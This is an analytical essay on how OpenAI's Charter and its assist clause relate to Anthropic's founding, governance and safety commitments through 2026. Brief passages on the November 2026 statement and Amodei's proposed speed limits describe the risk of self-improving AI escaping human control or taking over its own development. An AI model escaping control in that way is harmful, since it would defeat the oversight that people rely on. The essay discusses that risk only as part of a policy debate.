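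An agreement for OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic altogether would go further than a shared slowdown and would probably cause at least as much legal trouble. OpenAI could avoid some of that trouble by withdrawing on its own, but it could not do much to assist Anthropic without an agreement.

On the public evidence, the argument does not show that OpenAI must already stop competing with Anthropic and start assisting it. Its weakest premise is that Anthropic will reach AGI before OpenAI, and even with stronger evidence for that, people would still dispute who is safety-conscious. The argument does show that the two-year condition is no longer remote, so OpenAI has much less excuse for leaving the other conditions undefined.

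## How the Charter's commitments bear on Anthropic's founding

Toward the end of 2020, Dario Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, such as OpenAI, expected to make the world better by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Weeks later he left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues to start Anthropic, according to Hagey and Jin's history in To Vima.

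Big Technology's 2025 profile of Amodei describes what is probably the same memo, on "M" and "P" companies. Some colleagues found his long documents inspiring, while others found them heavy-handed. Neither account of the memo mentions the Charter.

### The memo and the Charter

The memo and the Charter both use the term "public goods", which OpenAI promised in the Charter to provide. This is weak evidence of a connection, because economists have used the term for decades and Amodei could have learned it elsewhere.

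OpenAI is described as a market company, but its Charter sounds closer to that of a public-good company. In it, OpenAI said that its primary duty was to humanity and that it would count a rival's success as its own if it had helped. If Amodei used OpenAI as his example of a market company, he probably thought it had drifted from the Charter, or that the Charter had never described it well. But the words "like OpenAI" could have been added by the reporters. OpenAI had also started selling access to GPT-3 that summer, which would explain the label regardless of the Charter.

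The memo and the assist clause also address different problems. Amodei's 75/25 mix concerns what a company works on from year to year, while the assist clause concerns a single decision late in the race. A company could devote three-quarters of its effort to public goods and still refuse to help a rival, or it could focus only on selling products until it stopped competing.

It is also unclear what the 75% measures. Anthropic would fail badly on revenue, since it earns its money by selling access to models. But revenue seems an unfair test of safety research, which brings in little money directly. Staff time or spending would make more sense, though someone would still have to decide whether training a leading model counts as market work or as a precondition for studying its risks.

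### Why they left

Amodei has given slightly different reasons for leaving OpenAI at different times. In a July 2023 interview, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (Fortune, 2023), he described a group that held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. They believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that scaling was not enough, because computing power alone does not give a model its values. The group trusted each other and wanted to work together.

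Two years later, Amodei emphasised leadership, telling Big Technology that "the leaders of a company, they have to be trustworthy people" and that someone who works for an insincere leader is "just contributing to something bad". He had directed OpenAI's model development but did not control when the company released models, how it deployed them, whom it hired or how it presented itself. Jack Clark, who left OpenAI with him, said they had spent half their time trying to convince other people of their views.

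These accounts are compatible, since a researcher who expects models to become very powerful has more reason to care who decides on their release. However, both come from Amodei when he was already running a competitor, and leaving because of trust in one's colleagues reflects better on him than leaving over a lost power struggle would.

In *Gods and Demons*, Karen Hao attributes the split to a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously, so he saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as both ordinary executive manoeuvring and a danger to humanity. Hao adds that Anthropic later emphasised this contrast for the sake of its reputation.

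Hagey and Jin accept that the founders had safety concerns but also describe disputes over power and credit. In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice president of research, and Altman told the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman had the executives write reviews of each other, and Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power.

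When Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. As reported, he did not ask OpenAI to restore the assist clause or change a safety policy. This is some evidence for the power explanation, though reporting to the board would also have helped someone who believed that Altman was misleading it. His terms also fit the harsher view of some people at OpenAI, who, according to Big Technology, saw his focus on safety as a route to controlling the company.

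Of these explanations, only Hagey and Jin's history mentions the Charter, reporting that Amodei felt he had not received enough credit for it. Amodei doesn't mention it in either interview, nor does Hao in her chapter.

The strongest argument for giving the Charter a larger role rests on the merger veto of 2019. Amodei saw the veto as a betrayal of the Charter, and Altman had denied that it existed. Hao's reference to the Microsoft deal may include this episode. If it does, a broken Charter promise contributed to the loss of trust that Amodei gives as a reason for leaving.

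The timing makes it doubtful that the veto was decisive. Amodei stayed for about eighteen months after discovering it, sought a promotion and led the GPT-3 project, which used more than half of OpenAI's computing power. People do stay in jobs after losing faith in their employers, particularly when the work is going well, but he had several later reasons to leave. He might well have left without a Charter, and might have left even if OpenAI had fully kept to it, since he would still have had to work with Brockman.

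### What Anthropic kept

According to Big Technology, Anthropic's founders began with a simple plan to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would pressure others to follow, and publish what they learned except for the models' core technical details. Much of this plan resembles the Charter, as do several of Anthropic's later commitments.

A resemblance between the Charter's commitments and Anthropic's is weaker evidence than a draft, founding document or founder's statement showing that Anthropic took a commitment from the Charter. There is no such direct evidence for any of the commitments below.

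| Commitment in the Charter | Closest match at Anthropic | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | Public-benefit purpose and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Resemblance |
| Long-term safety | Responsible Scaling Policy | Resemblance |
| Technical leadership | Amodei's case for building frontier models | Close resemblance |
| Cooperative orientation | Publishing safety research, coordinating with rivals | Resemblance |
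| Assist clause | No equivalent promise identified | Contrast |

Anthropic chose a legal form that gives its commitment to broad benefit more force than OpenAI gave the Charter's in 2018. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its certificate of incorporation defines its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. But a duty to balance is weaker than the Charter's "primary fiduciary duty" and the 2019 agreement in which OpenAI's investors accepted that the Charter came before profit.

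Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. But a separate company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a post by a critic who goes further, calling the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence.

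The Charter warned against AGI concentrating power, and Anthropic's trust, which has no financial stake in the company, is a reasonable response. Leaving a few founders with so many votes is harder to reconcile with that warning. But all of Anthropic's structure can be explained without the Charter. The founders had just spent years arguing over who controlled OpenAI, and this alone would have given them reason to care about board seats.

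The closest match is on technical leadership. OpenAI argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. Amodei makes nearly the same argument for Anthropic, saying that a company has much more influence over its competitors' safety practices when it is at the frontier. Since he worked on the Charter, he could have carried the idea from OpenAI to Anthropic, or brought it to the Charter in the first place. Many of his colleagues also believed it, so the match is only weak evidence that Anthropic's founding drew on the Charter in particular.

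### "Race to the top" and the assist clause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the strategy he calls a "race to the top" grew out of the theory of change that led to Anthropic's founding. Anthropic would build AI carefully and its competitors would copy its safety practices, which would reduce risk across the whole industry.

Amodei gives an example from hiring. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. He does not name the practices or companies here, so the claim is hard to check, but the mechanism is plausible when talented researchers are scarce.

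The Charter contains an early version of the "race to the top" idea, because OpenAI promised to push other developers to adopt its safety research. The assist clause works against such a race by taking OpenAI out of the competition, which is what leads companies to copy each other's safety practices to win staff and customers.

A company could follow both strategies by pressing its rivals to improve for years, then stepping aside when one of them was close to AGI. Amodei has adopted only the first. He comes closest to promising to yield when he says that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". A rival's lead would not meet that condition, which concerns Anthropic's view of the technology. If anything, a safe and capable competitor would be evidence that safe AI was possible, and so a reason for Anthropic to continue.

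This omission is striking because Amodei once put preserving the assist clause first among his safety demands. He may have concluded from the Microsoft deal that such promises mean little when the people in charge don't want to keep them. He may also doubt that any rival would qualify as value-aligned, since in early 2026 he was comparing OpenAI and other competitors to tobacco companies. Or he may have found, as OpenAI did, that a promise to stop competing is awkward to explain to investors. He has not said publicly which of these reasons applies, if any.

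Market pressure can spread inexpensive precautions, but probably not the burdensome ones that matter most near AGI. The assist clause was meant to address this weakness in the race to the top. Suppose a safety test costs a laboratory 1% of its budget (an invented figure) and makes hiring noticeably easier. Its competitors then have a good reason to copy it. But if the laboratory pauses for six months, its competitors gain six months by not pausing.

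Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but speeds up the field. By September 2026 he had concluded that the companies needed to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedding outside evaluators in each laboratory, coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the limits would need other companies and government support. He argued that coordination would buy time without developers losing their commercial advantage, which OpenAI had offered to give up in the assist clause.

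### The February 2026 policy change

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied the safeguards the company needed to the dangers its models could pose. The policy once included a commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not provide enough assurance about the risks, which could have meant losing the lead. That commitment went further than the Charter, which contains no promise to hold back a system.

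In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A news story on ArcaMax about the decision also mentioned Amodei's departure from OpenAI, which it attributed partly to his concern that OpenAI was putting commercialisation and speed ahead of safety. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Her remarks appear in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She also thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm existing chatbots do.

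*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an October reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin in which Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A serious argument for this view is that if one company pauses while the others continue, it loses influence over them and the world may be no safer. OpenAI's assist clause avoids part of this problem because OpenAI would yield only to a project it judged safety-conscious, whereas a company that pauses under a scaling policy may be giving ground to a reckless one.

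A commitment to pause is valuable mainly because it binds a company when stopping is expensive. Anthropic removed its commitment as competition intensified, which gave outsiders less reason to rely on its remaining promises. The change also moved Anthropic closer to the Charter's approach to long-term safety, in which a company promises effort but sets no fixed point at which it must stop even if others continue.

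### The November 2026 statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

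More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's head, Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Such a mixed group probably does not share a definition of "safe", so the number of signatures is better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of the dangers of its models.

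Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers' announcement accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, abandoning in February its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. It is well established that Anthropic dropped the commitments, though "quietly" is unfair because the decision made the news at the time. Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing supports the charge about self-improvement. He says that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

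The signatories also say that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. They single out Anthropic because it benefits from a reputation for safety, so their criticism does not imply that OpenAI is safer. Their closing accusation, that Anthropic is trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good", resembles what some of Amodei's colleagues said about him at OpenAI in 2020.

Amodei had answered similar criticism about a month earlier, in his reply to Calvin. He listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, such as supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, and restricting what its models will do in biology. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Amodei accepted that Anthropic had made mistakes and agreed that it could have handled some things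 better, including its comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is close to the opposite of the assist clause.

Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions had serious downsides, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. On lobbying, Amodei said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Calvin's complaint was about a later draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

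Amodei's November essay also bears on the charge about self-improvement. In it he proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, and said that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following his proposals voluntarily. But he rejected a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.
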